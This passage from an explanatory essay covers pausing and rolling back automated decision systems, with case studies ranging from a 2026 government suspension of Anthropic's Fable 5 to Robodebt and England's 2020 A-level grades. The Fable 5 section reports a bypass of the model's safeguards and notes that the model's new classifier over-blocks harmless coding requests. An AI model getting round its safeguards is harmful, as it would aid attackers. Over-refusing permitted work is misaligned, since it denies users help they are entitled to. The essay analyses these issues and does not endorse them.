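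The government has said much less publicly. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so its case has to be pieced together from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also recounts a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

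Officials' best argument was about the model's ability, since they told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. If so, even if the examples in Amazon's report were ordinary, a way around the model's safeguards might eventually have led to something much worse. This would justify concern about the whole class of model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The argument is weaker support for an order that the government tied to one narrow bypass.

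### Was it a false alarm?

No published review has found Fable 5 either sound or faulty. The lifting of the controls does not settle the question, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then. The change does not prove there was a serious fault either, because a company that cannot sell its best product has a strong reason to fix whatever the government objects to.

The most important question is how much a bypassed Fable 5 would have added to what attackers could already do. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this bypass added almost nothing, and the suspension prevented almost no harm. An independent tester could check by giving the same tasks to Fable 5 and to weaker models. The tester would also need to see whether the bypass worked for harder attacks, since Amazon's examples may not have been the worst the bypass allowed. The record is less favourable to Anthropic here, because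 Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first round of testing.

Usage logs could show whether anyone exploited the weakness before 12 June. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it, so logs from the launch week would have been gone by mid-July unless someone saved them. The government could also publish the results of its tests. CAISI's view is particularly unclear. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had rejected the first fixes.

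On the public evidence, the suspension was probably a false alarm about this bypass. Officials may still have been right to act on 12 June, when they had a warning from a credible company and little time to test it. But a pause of two or three days would have been easier to defend than the 19-day pause, because Anthropic had compared the bypass with other models' abilities by the first evening, and government testers could have repeated the comparison.

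Nobody has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost. Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Many of them had a good fallback, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online. But a company that has tested its product with one model may have to retest it with another.

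The fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the added false alarms against the benefit. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The order may also make future warnings rarer. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

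### What the vaccine pauses cost

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six recipients developed a rare type of blood clot in the brain together with a low platelet count. By 21 April, physicians at the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of the wider clotting syndrome among 7.98 million doses. Thirteen of the 15 patients were women under 50, and three of the 15 had died.

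The CDC's advisory committee voted 10–4 on 23 April to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) explains the decision. Resuming for six months at half the earlier pace would prevent an estimated 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19, with 26 expected cases of the clotting syndrome.

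Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths the ten-day pause could have led to. A proportional share of the deaths prevented is about 30 to 80, or twice that at the full earlier pace of vaccination. By the same estimate, the pause avoided one to three clotting cases. The real number of deaths was probably much lower, because most people who missed an appointment could get this or another vaccine later. The pause also gave doctors time to learn not to treat these clots with heparin, a common drug for other clots.

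The alarm was about a real risk. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths by June 2022, among more than 17 million Americans who had received the vaccine. Yet the reviewers concluded that vaccination should continue. Reviewers of an AI system could likewise confirm a fault and still find that the system does more good than harm, for example if a diagnostic program misses a few tumours but catches more than the doctors who would replace it.

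European countries had faced a similar choice over the AstraZeneca vaccine a month earlier. By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency had received 30 reports of clotting events among about 5 million people given the vaccine, no more than it would expect in the general population. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended the vaccine. The agency said on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed within about a week. Denmark and Norway never did, and a dozen countries later restricted the vaccine to older people.

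### Did the pauses damage trust?

Many experts feared that pausing one vaccine would put people off all of them. Confidence in the paused vaccines did fall. The share of Americans willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine dropped from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. In a survey around the time of the European suspensions, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe than safe.

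The effect on vaccination as a whole is less clear. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. Before the pause, vaccination was rising at similar rates in both groups. Afterwards, the share of adults with a first dose in the countries that paused was 0.52 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the other nine, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.86).

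That result rules out a collapse, but not moderate damage. The P value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 6.5 points to a rise of about 5.5. The study also left out Denmark and Norway, where any loss of trust might have been greatest. News of the suspensions may also have worried people in countries that did not suspend, which would make the two groups of countries look more alike.

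*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated adults in the United States. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Comparing only early April with late April would therefore have made the pause look like the cause of a trend that began before it. The share probably rose partly because willing people got vaccinated and so left the unvaccinated group. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling and began to rise during the pause.

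The COVID States Project interviewed some of the same people before and after the announcement and, in *Assessing the impact of the pause* (2021), judged major negative effects on attitudes very unlikely. The main contrary result comes from a Stanford study, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, which estimates how vaccination would have spread without the pause and finds that the pause significantly reduced it. This estimate depends on the model because the data included no comparable country without a pause. The surveys are limited too, because people do not always do what they tell pollsters. Together, the studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of trust is unlikely, at least after a short pause with a public explanation and a quick decision.

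Good alternatives also limited the damage. Americans could take one of two other vaccines, and research cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that Italians switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer. The blog Absolutely Maybe argues that South Africa's April pause did much more harm because the country had so little vaccine of any kind. Even in the United States, health departments had been relying on the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine for homeless and homebound people, whom they struggled to reach twice, so an average can hide serious harm to people for whom the alternatives don't work.

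### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records showed only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient did not supply payslips, the system spread the income evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other six, could appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money.

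In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

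Officials had several opportunities to stop:

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law | Adopted the scheme the next year without changing the law |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt | Did not appeal, and kept averaging in other cases |
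| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold until its unfairness was fixed | Rejected the recommendation |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found no proper legal basis for averaging | Never had the advice finalized |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November |

The Senate committee asked for the scheme to be paused in 2017, but it ran for another 29 months. A pause would have delayed the collection of debts that really existed, but the government could still have collected most of them later. Claimants could not so easily recover from a demand for money they did not have. According to the royal commission, the government expected the scheme to save about A$4.8 billion, but it had a net cost of about A$565 million.

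### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a full year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had made a small mistake or had not paid part of the childcare bill. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that, until 2018, the scores had depended partly on whether applicants held Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory.

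By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion before further damages and the cost of handling claims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

As in Australia, a lawyer inside the organization had given a clear warning. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents whose benefits it had stopped in 2014, and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the national ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families in the same group and also recommended compensation, but the authority did not begin to pay until more than two years later.

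Pausing the risk model in 2017 would have helped only some of the victims. The model influenced which files staff opened, but the demands for full repayment came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. An effective pause would have had to cover the repayment demands as well as the software. Late alarms continued after these scandals, and an Australian dispute over jobseekers' payments included a ten-month delay.

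### Why one error is easier to see

A pause begins on a specific date, and somebody has to announce it. When Fable 5 went offline, its users noticed the same evening and knew whom to blame. Robodebt's mistakes, by contrast, reached people in separate letters. Many recipients no longer had the payslips that would have disproved the claim, and whatever they paid looked like a saving in the government's accounts. The agency could see the disruption a pause would cause much more easily than the harm the scheme was doing to other people.

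During the vaccine pause, doctors could identify the six patients with clots but not the people who would die of COVID-19 because they had missed a dose. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, studied how people understood the CDC's announcement. After reading that there had been "a small number of reports", 58% of the 557 respondents guessed that this meant 100 cases or more, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness.

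These differences bias decision-makers in different ways. Benefits officials who stop a system face a backlog, a budget gap and awkward questions about past decisions, so they are tempted to wait. Security officials who have received a specific warning have an incentive to act quickly. If hackers had used the Fable 5 bypass on 13 June, investigators would have asked what Bessent did after Jassy's call, whereas Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the shutdown.

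Companies usually prefer to wait, because a pause costs them revenue immediately while much of the harm from a faulty product falls on others. Anthropic had an incentive to call the bypass minor whether or not it was. But the same company can be overcautious about individual requests. Refusing to help a programmer with harmless code causes a small annoyance that few people hear about, while helping one attacker could cause a scandal. This may be partly why the fix blocked too much.

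Successful pauses are also easy to mistake for false alarms. If a pause prevents harm, critics can say that nothing would have happened anyway. The lack of a confirmed attack using the Fable 5 bypass could mean that the suspension worked or that it was never needed.

Decision-makers can correct for some of this by estimating both kinds of harm in the same document, as the CDC's advisers did when they compared deaths prevented with expected clotting cases. A benefits agency can uncover hidden errors by reopening a random sample of its decisions. If it checked 400 debts and found 100 wrong, it could estimate the overall error rate at roughly 21% to 29%, even if nobody had complained.

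## Choosing between a pause, a cap and a return to an earlier method

Once the evidence is strong enough to act on, the decision about how much of the system to stop depends on where the fault seems to lie and on who or what will decide the cases instead. Stopping the whole system can do more harm than the suspected fault.

### From human approval to full shutdown

| Measure | Harm it stops | What it leaves running | When it fits |
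|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of adverse decisions | Errors that a reviewer can spot in the file | The software, which still drafts every decision | Reviewers have the time and authority to refuse |
| Limits on volume, place or type of case | Harm outside the limits | The fault itself, inside the limits | The fault seems confined to certain cases, or auditors need a small live sample |
| Stricter score threshold | Adverse decisions in borderline cases | Adverse decisions at high scores, including wrong ones | The scores rank people correctly but the cut-off is too low |
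| Halt to decisions that hurt people | Wrongful refusals, cuts and penalties | Approvals, right and wrong | A wrongful approval is cheap or easy to correct |
| Previous version | Faults that arrived with an update | Older faults, and any policy that both versions apply | The trouble began with a known change |
| Old manual method | Faults in the software | Human error, and any unlawful rule that staff also follow | Trained staff and usable records still exist |
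| Full shutdown | Everything the system does wrong | Nothing, so cases wait unless another method takes over | One more bad decision could be catastrophic, or people can do without the service |

The order is approximate. For example, a limit of ten cases a week is stronger in practice than a return to last month's version. An operator can also combine several measures.

The benefit of a stricter threshold is easy to misjudge because it depends on whether the system ranks cases correctly. Suppose a benefits agency's software scores claims for fraud risk from 0 to 100 and stops payment at 70. Raising the cut-off to 90 helps if riskier claims score higher. It helps much less if the software wrongly adds 40 points to every part-time worker's score, because many of those workers will still score above 90. Xu's mortgage models showed the same difference, in that recalibration can fix a wrong total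 but not a wrong ranking.

Australia eventually halted only the harmful decisions in Robodebt, when it stopped raising debts on income averaging alone. Limits on where a system can operate, or on how many units can run, suit systems that act in the physical world, and regulators of driverless fleets apply them in stages. Operators often prefer limits to a pause. For example, Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), they proposed more safeguards while continuing to stress the technology's benefits.

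### The 2023 list of deployment corrections

An early catalogue of such measures came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They wrote for companies that develop the most capable AI models and control access to them over the internet, and they sorted the companies' options into five categories:

- *User-based restrictions* block particular users, or admit only approved ones.
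- *Access frequency limits* restrict how many requests or outputs the model handles in a given time.
- *Capability or feature restrictions* filter dangerous outputs, for instance, or stop the model from carrying out tasks on its own.
- *Use case restrictions* forbid high-stakes applications or limit the other software a model can operate.
- *Shutdown* ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

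The categories apply fairly easily to decision systems. A frequency limit becomes a cap on the number of cases, and a feature restriction can stop the software from refusing claims. A rollback has no category of its own, and O'Brien's team mention it mainly to warn that a developer may also have to withdraw older versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault.

O'Brien's team recommended combining the measures. In one of their scenarios, a company cuts the number of requests that customers can make per hour but exempts emergency services and other safety-critical users it approved in advance. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the controls for everyone. The team also proposed automatic triggers for faults that spread quickly, and manual ones for problems that no preset threshold would catch.

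Shutting down a model will probably become harder as other products come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. A shutdown is much harder for an agency that has run a system for five years and let its clerks go.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists these corrections among the problems that still need technical work. Popchanovska and colleagues classified what organizations did after real incidents. They separate restrictions on a system or its features from limits on who can use it and where, such as the blocking of ChatGPT in Italy. They also distinguish limits imposed in response to an incident from standing rules about access. An older taxonomy that they compare with theirs puts emergency shutdown, rollback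 and containment under a single heading.

### The fallback is half of the choice

A pause replaces the system's errors with those of whatever method takes over. Suppose an agency's clerks wrongly refuse 9% of valid claims, while its software wrongly refuses 12% if it is faulty and 5% if it is sound. For every hundred valid claims, returning decisions to the clerks prevents three wrongful refusals if the software is faulty and adds four if it is sound. Leaving aside delay and switching costs, a pause is justified under the threshold formula only if the probability of a fault is at least 57% (4 / (3 + 4)).

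If the clerks wrongly refused only 6%, a pause would save six claimants or harm one, and the threshold would fall to 14%. Because a difference of three percentage points in the clerks' error rate changes the threshold that much, an agency may learn more from auditing 500 of its clerks' old decisions than from spending another month on the software.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at about 18. Universities usually offer places on condition that the applicant gets certain grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades.

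Ofqual asked teachers for two things: the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of the students in each subject. For all but small groups, the algorithm used the ranking and ignored the teacher's grade. It worked in three steps:

1. It took the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject.
2. It adjusted that distribution if this year's students had stronger or weaker past results than their predecessors.
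3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

If the second step gave a class of 20 two A* grades, the top grade, the two students the teacher ranked highest received them. An exceptional student at a school with no recent A* grades in the subject had little chance of getting one. Past results were too sparse for groups of fewer than 15 students, so the teachers' own grades counted for more.

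Ofqual combined human and statistical judgement in this way partly because people rank students more accurately than they predict grades, according to its report on the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Nearly all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how their students would do on a good day. Ofqual warned that using teachers' grades alone would raise the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, and called the likely overall results "implausibly high".

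When Ofqual tested the algorithm on 2019 data, more than 90% of students at schools with at least ten entrants came within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. Students were about as likely to get exactly the right grade as in normal marking. But Ofqual acknowledged in its report that this comparison assumes the teachers' rankings were correct. And a student whose result is one grade too low can still lose a university place.

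### The withdrawal

Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About 177,000 of the 275,000 students had at least one grade lowered and none raised. The education secretary promised that students could appeal on the basis of their mock exams, but Ofqual published guidance on these appeals and quickly withdrew it on 15 August, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

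On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the algorithm. Students would get their teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to the official announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*. The withdrawal was permanent, but officials had to choose a fallback, as they would for an interim measure. They could act within four days because schools had submitted the replacement grades in June.

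The fallback raised grades as much as Ofqual had predicted. Whieldon (2020) reported in *Top results at A-level almost double under new system* that the A* share reached 14.3%, nearly double the 2019 share. The overall figures in the table below come from Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) and *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021), and the figures for types of school come from Ofqual's results analysis.

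| Share of entries at grade A or above | 2019 exams | 2020 algorithm | 2020 final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Independent (fee-paying) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state-funded) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, identifies the widespread belief that the algorithm had disadvantaged poorer students as a key cause of the anger. The table gives that belief some support, since independent schools gained more from the algorithm than sixth-form colleges did, partly because their small classes more often kept the teachers' grades. The gap between them was 21 percentage points in 2019 and 27 under the algorithm, but the fallback widened it further, to 29 in the final grades. Ofqual found no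 evidence of systematic bias in either set of grades, and points out that a general rise in grades shows up most at grade A in schools where many students are already close to it. Tes reports that Ofqual later found teachers' grades were half a grade higher on average than in previous years but introduced no substantial bias.

Before the results came out, staff could have taken the narrower measure of holding back and checking only the calculated grades that were more than one grade away from the teacher's. These made up about 4% of the total, or roughly 26,000 entries. The statistics regulator found that there had been little human review of individual results and that complaints about such cases were predictable. This check would still have missed the students who lost a place by a single grade, so it might have eased the dispute but not ended it.

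### What happened to university places

The higher grades changed admissions for only some of the students who received them. On 19 August, the national admissions service UCAS (2020) counted 160,000 students in England with improved A-level grades. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first-choice university. Only about 15,000 had missed that place and now met its A-level conditions, and 90% of these had chosen a university that requires high grades.

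Honouring those offers required more places. The government lifted its temporary limits on student numbers, but universities warned that they still might not have room for everyone eligible, according to Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* (2020). Three weeks later, 87% of the affected group across the UK had a place at one of their original choices or at a comparable university, and fewer than 10% had no place, according to UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020).

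UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?* reports that by the end of the year, 15 of the most selective universities had taken 18.5% more British 18-year-olds than in 2019, and total acceptances had risen by 4.5% to 485,400. The grades do not explain all of this growth. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, also credited a rise in applicants from outside the EU for growth at the more demanding universities. A better measure of the reversal's effect is the 7.5% growth in acceptances at those universities between the change of policy and the end of the cycle, reported in Times Higher Education's *Top universities grew intake by 8 per cent after grading shift*.

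Giving everyone the higher of two grades worked tolerably well because universities could admit more students. This remedy would be much harder to apply to organ transplants or social housing, where helping one person usually means another goes without.

The lasting effects on fairness look small. *Beyond teacher assessed grades* (Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues, 2026) compared students with similar exam results at 16. Before the pandemic, private-school students entered degree courses ranked about ten percentiles higher than those entered by state-school students. The gap hardly changed in 2020 but widened somewhat in 2021, when the government cancelled exams again and relied on a new system of teacher assessment. That year the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and the share of grades at A or above rose to 44.3%. The statistics regulator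 worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash.

### Does human approval catch errors?

Requiring human approval disrupts a service less than most other measures, because the software keeps running and a person has to approve only the decisions that could harm someone. It protects people only to the extent that this person notices mistakes.

Default judgments in American courts are a useful comparison. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the papers before a judge grants it. Law students audited 188 such judgments from the Superior Court of Los Angeles for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In 4% of cases they found major defects that should have prevented any judgment, in 10% they found inconsistencies that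 should have reduced the amount, and in 32% they found other errors that should have sent the papers back for amendment.

The court's attorneys must verify more than a dozen requirements in each case, and a case file averages 55 pages. They spend about four minutes on a case, while the students took 14. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, which would take about 7,000 hours at the students' pace instead of 2,000.

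Companies prepared these claims, not a decision system, but the reviewer's position is similar. The reviewer receives a finished file, has little time, and rarely hears an objection from the person affected. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. An agency that adds an approval step without adding staff should expect reviewers to miss many errors.

Software can also help the reviewer. Worledge's team built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the file. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked without it. On requirements that involved a long search through documents, it cut errors by up to 62%. The students had more time than court staff, so the unaided group probably did better than unaided staff would in practice.

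This is good evidence for combining people and software, but it applies only partly to a system under review, because the reviewer has to catch mistakes made by the same software that is making the recommendations. The form of those recommendations seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which general explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and others in which checkable evidence made them less likely to accept it. A reviewer should therefore see the payslip behind a proposed benefit cut, and ideally form a view before seeing the score.

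Evidence from real decisions is scarcer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, identifies only one randomized field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. It also describes laboratory experiments, in which only some participants see a risk score, and observational studies, many of which compare courts before and after they adopted a tool. Overrides are especially hard to study because the judges who reject a recommendation may be handling unusual cases. One team addressed this by studying courts that assign cases to judges at random.

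An operator can test its reviewers without waiting for the research to mature, by adding 50 files with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 30, they are probably missing about 40% of similar errors. The override rate alone would not show this, because a low rate could mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is nearly always right.

### When staff cannot handle every case

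A manual fallback also needs enough people. Suppose an agency's software decides 3,000 benefit claims a week, and its staff can decide only 1,200. During a full pause, 1,800 claims a week go undecided, and after 12 weeks 21,600 are waiting. Someone who applied at the end of the pause would wait 18 weeks if staff kept working at the same rate.

The agency could instead let the software go on approving the claims that clearly qualify and send everything else to staff. If the software approves a share *a* of *N* weekly claims, and staff can decide *S* a week, the backlog after *T* weeks is

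T × ((1 − a) × N − S)

or zero if that is negative. For this agency it works out as follows:

| Share the software still approves | Claims for staff each week | Claims waiting after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 21,600 |
| 30% | 2,100 | 10,800 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 0 |

At 60%, nobody waits and the software can no longer refuse anyone, but staff have no spare capacity. If careful review takes twice as long as the agency assumed, staff can decide only 600 claims a week, and 7,200 will be waiting after 12 weeks.

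Wrongful approvals also cost money. In this example, the software would approve 21,600 claims over 12 weeks. If 3% were wrong, the agency would pay 648 people who did not qualify. A full pause would cause about 130,000 weeks of waiting by the time it ended, or about 200 weeks for each wrongful approval avoided. On those figures, continued approval is better unless one wrongful payment does as much harm as 200 weeks of delay. The comparison favors the pause because it assumes that staff approve nobody wrongly and ignores the wait after the pause ends.

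An agency may be able to recover a wrongful payment, but Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal show how much harm careless recovery can do. Sometimes an over-generous decision turns out well. Tuckett and colleagues studied students who received teachers' grades at 16 and went on to advanced courses. In the group with the weakest earlier results, which probably included many students whom exams would have kept out, 67.5% completed their courses, compared with 80% to 90% of students on such courses overall. Too many of them finished for the generous grades to be simply a mistake, though the pandemic complicates the comparison.

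The suspected software also still determines which claims are clear. If it scores one ethnic group unfairly, that group's valid claims will wait in the slower queue while other people are paid at once. Staff should therefore track waiting times by group and check a random sample of the approvals, though both tasks take time out of the 1,200.

In safety work, a favourable decision may be the dangerous one. If a screening program wrongly clears a scan, a patient with a tumour goes home untreated. An operator who suspects missed tumours should let the program keep flagging scans but have doctors read every scan it would have cleared. If the program would clear 90% of 3,000 scans a week and the doctors can read 1,200, there will be 18,000 unread scans after 12 weeks, almost as many as under a full pause. The hospital then has to find more readers, screen fewer people or have the doctors start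 with the patients at highest risk.

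## Carrying out the rollback in software

An operator can return quickly to an earlier version of a decision system only if it prepared before anything went wrong. Most of the preparation is part of *staged deployment*, which means releasing new software gradually while keeping the old version ready. Web companies do this routinely. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which rents kitchens to delivery restaurants, sends more than 80% of its service releases to a small share of traffic first.

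### How staged deployment works

The operator starts by saving each version of the system as a complete package, including the model, the code around it, settings such as score thresholds, and the steps that turn a claim form into the model's inputs. Reinstalling last month's model with this month's data processing would create a combination that nobody has tested. The operator also records which version decided each case so that it can later find the people affected by a faulty version.

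The new version then runs silently. The operator sends it a copy of each incoming case but acts only on the old version's answer. Comparing the answers shows where the versions disagree, though staff still have to work out which one is right. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, warns that the copies can disturb the live service if both versions share stored data, and that test traffic on a billing system could lead card companies to charge real customers. A benefits agency would have to ensure the silent version cannot send letters or stop payments.

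After that, the new version decides a small share of real cases. This is called a canary release, after the canaries miners used to detect gas. If nothing goes wrong, engineers increase the share in stages. Google advises testing only one change at a time, so that engineers can tell which change caused a problem.

Two methods make a rollback fast. One is a feature flag, a setting that the software checks before it uses a function. Changing the setting can turn the function off within seconds, without writing or installing new code. With separate flags for refusals and approvals, an agency could halt only the decisions that hurt people. The other method is to keep a complete installation of the old version ready on its own machines. Returning to it then only requires redirecting cases, but the operator pays for twice the computing capacity.

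The software can also roll back automatically. It compares the new version with the old one on a few measures and sends all cases back to the old version if the difference exceeds a limit. The comparison should use cases from the same period, because this week's cases may differ from last week's for reasons unrelated to the software. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. Unreliable measures cause false alarms, and staff who see too many may ignore the warnings or disable the check.

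### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency decides 3,000 claims a week with software that refuses 10% of them. A new version has a fault that makes it refuse 20%, and all the extra refusals are wrong. The agency plans the release like this:

- The new version decides 5% of claims, picked at random, or 150 a week.
- The agency measures the percentage of claims that the new version refuses.
- The limit is 15%.
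- The first check comes after one week.

By then the new version has refused about 30 of the 150 claims it has decided, more than the limit of 22, so the software sends all further claims to the old version. About 15 of those refusals were wrong. If the agency had released the new version to everyone, it would have decided 3,000 claims that week and wrongly refused 300.

The agency has to measure the two versions separately, because the refusal rate across all claims would rise only from 10% to 10.5%, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

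Waiting a week makes the check more reliable. With 150 claims, it catches this fault about 94% of the time and stops a sound version about 3% of the time. A check after 20 claims would catch the fault 59% of the time and stop a sound version 13% of the time. An agency that repeats the check every week needs the stricter limits that apply to repeated testing.

The refusal rate is a convenient measure because the agency knows it immediately, but it can miss serious faults. A new version that refused the usual 10% of claims, but the wrong ones, would pass. Successful appeals are a better sign of wrongful refusals, but they arrive late. If every appeal takes 12 weeks, the agency will not have all the results for the first week's decisions until the end of week 13. The number of people exposed then depends mostly on whether the agency keeps expanding the release in the meantime:

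| Release plan | Measure | Claims decided before the return | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of claims | Refusal rate after one week | 150 | 15 |
| All claims at once | Refusal rate after one week | 3,000 | 300 |
| 5% of claims throughout | Appeals, at the end of week 13 | 1,950 | 195 |
| 5%, then 25%, then everyone from week 3 | Appeals, at the end of week 13 | 33,900 | 3,390 |

Even 13 weeks is optimistic, because there are only about 30 refusals in the first week and many people never appeal. Google recommends that a trial last at least as long as the system takes to process one unit of work. For decisions about people, a sensible equivalent is the time it takes to find out whether a decision was right.

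### Why decision systems are harder to reverse than web pages

A lender may not learn for years that its software approved the wrong borrowers, whereas a web page that fails to load shows the error within a second, and the visitor can try again after the repair. The operator can shorten the wait by having staff decide a random sample of the same cases again within days. This takes staff time and catches only errors that a person can see in the file.

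The old version may also be out of date. If benefit rates rose in April, a version from March will pay everyone too little. Changes in the population are harder to notice. In Xu's study of mortgage models, the model frozen in 2015 showed signs of ranking borrowers less well by 2018. An operator can guard against this by continuing to run the old version after the new one takes over, without acting on its answers, and checking whether they get worse.

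Other software may have come to depend on the new version. For example, the payment system may now expect a score from 0 to 100, while the old version produced a grade from A to E. A claim can also start under the new version and continue under the old one. If the new version requests an extra document from a claimant, the old version may not be able to process the reply. Google recommends using the same version for every step of a piece of work, and an agency could do this with each claim. After a rollback, however, staff would have to finish the claims that the faulty version had started.

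If the fallback is a manual method, the staff must still know how to use it. Clerks who have spent three years approving the software's recommendations may no longer be able to decide a difficult claim from the documents. An agency could have its clerks keep deciding a random 5% of claims without seeing the software's recommendation. This would preserve their skill and give auditors an up-to-date comparison between people and software.

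Finally, an operator that uses a supplier's model over the internet cannot restore a version that the supplier has withdrawn, and it may not know when the supplier changes something. Its contract needs to guarantee access to the previous version for a fixed period and require notice of changes. Without these terms, the operator should test a second supplier's model in advance.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

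On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error, and an attempted rollback made the losses worse. Knight was using conventional trading software, not AI, but the same mistakes could happen in any automated system. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

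Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. An old function called Power Peg had once done this, and it stopped when the small orders had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had activated Power Peg after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

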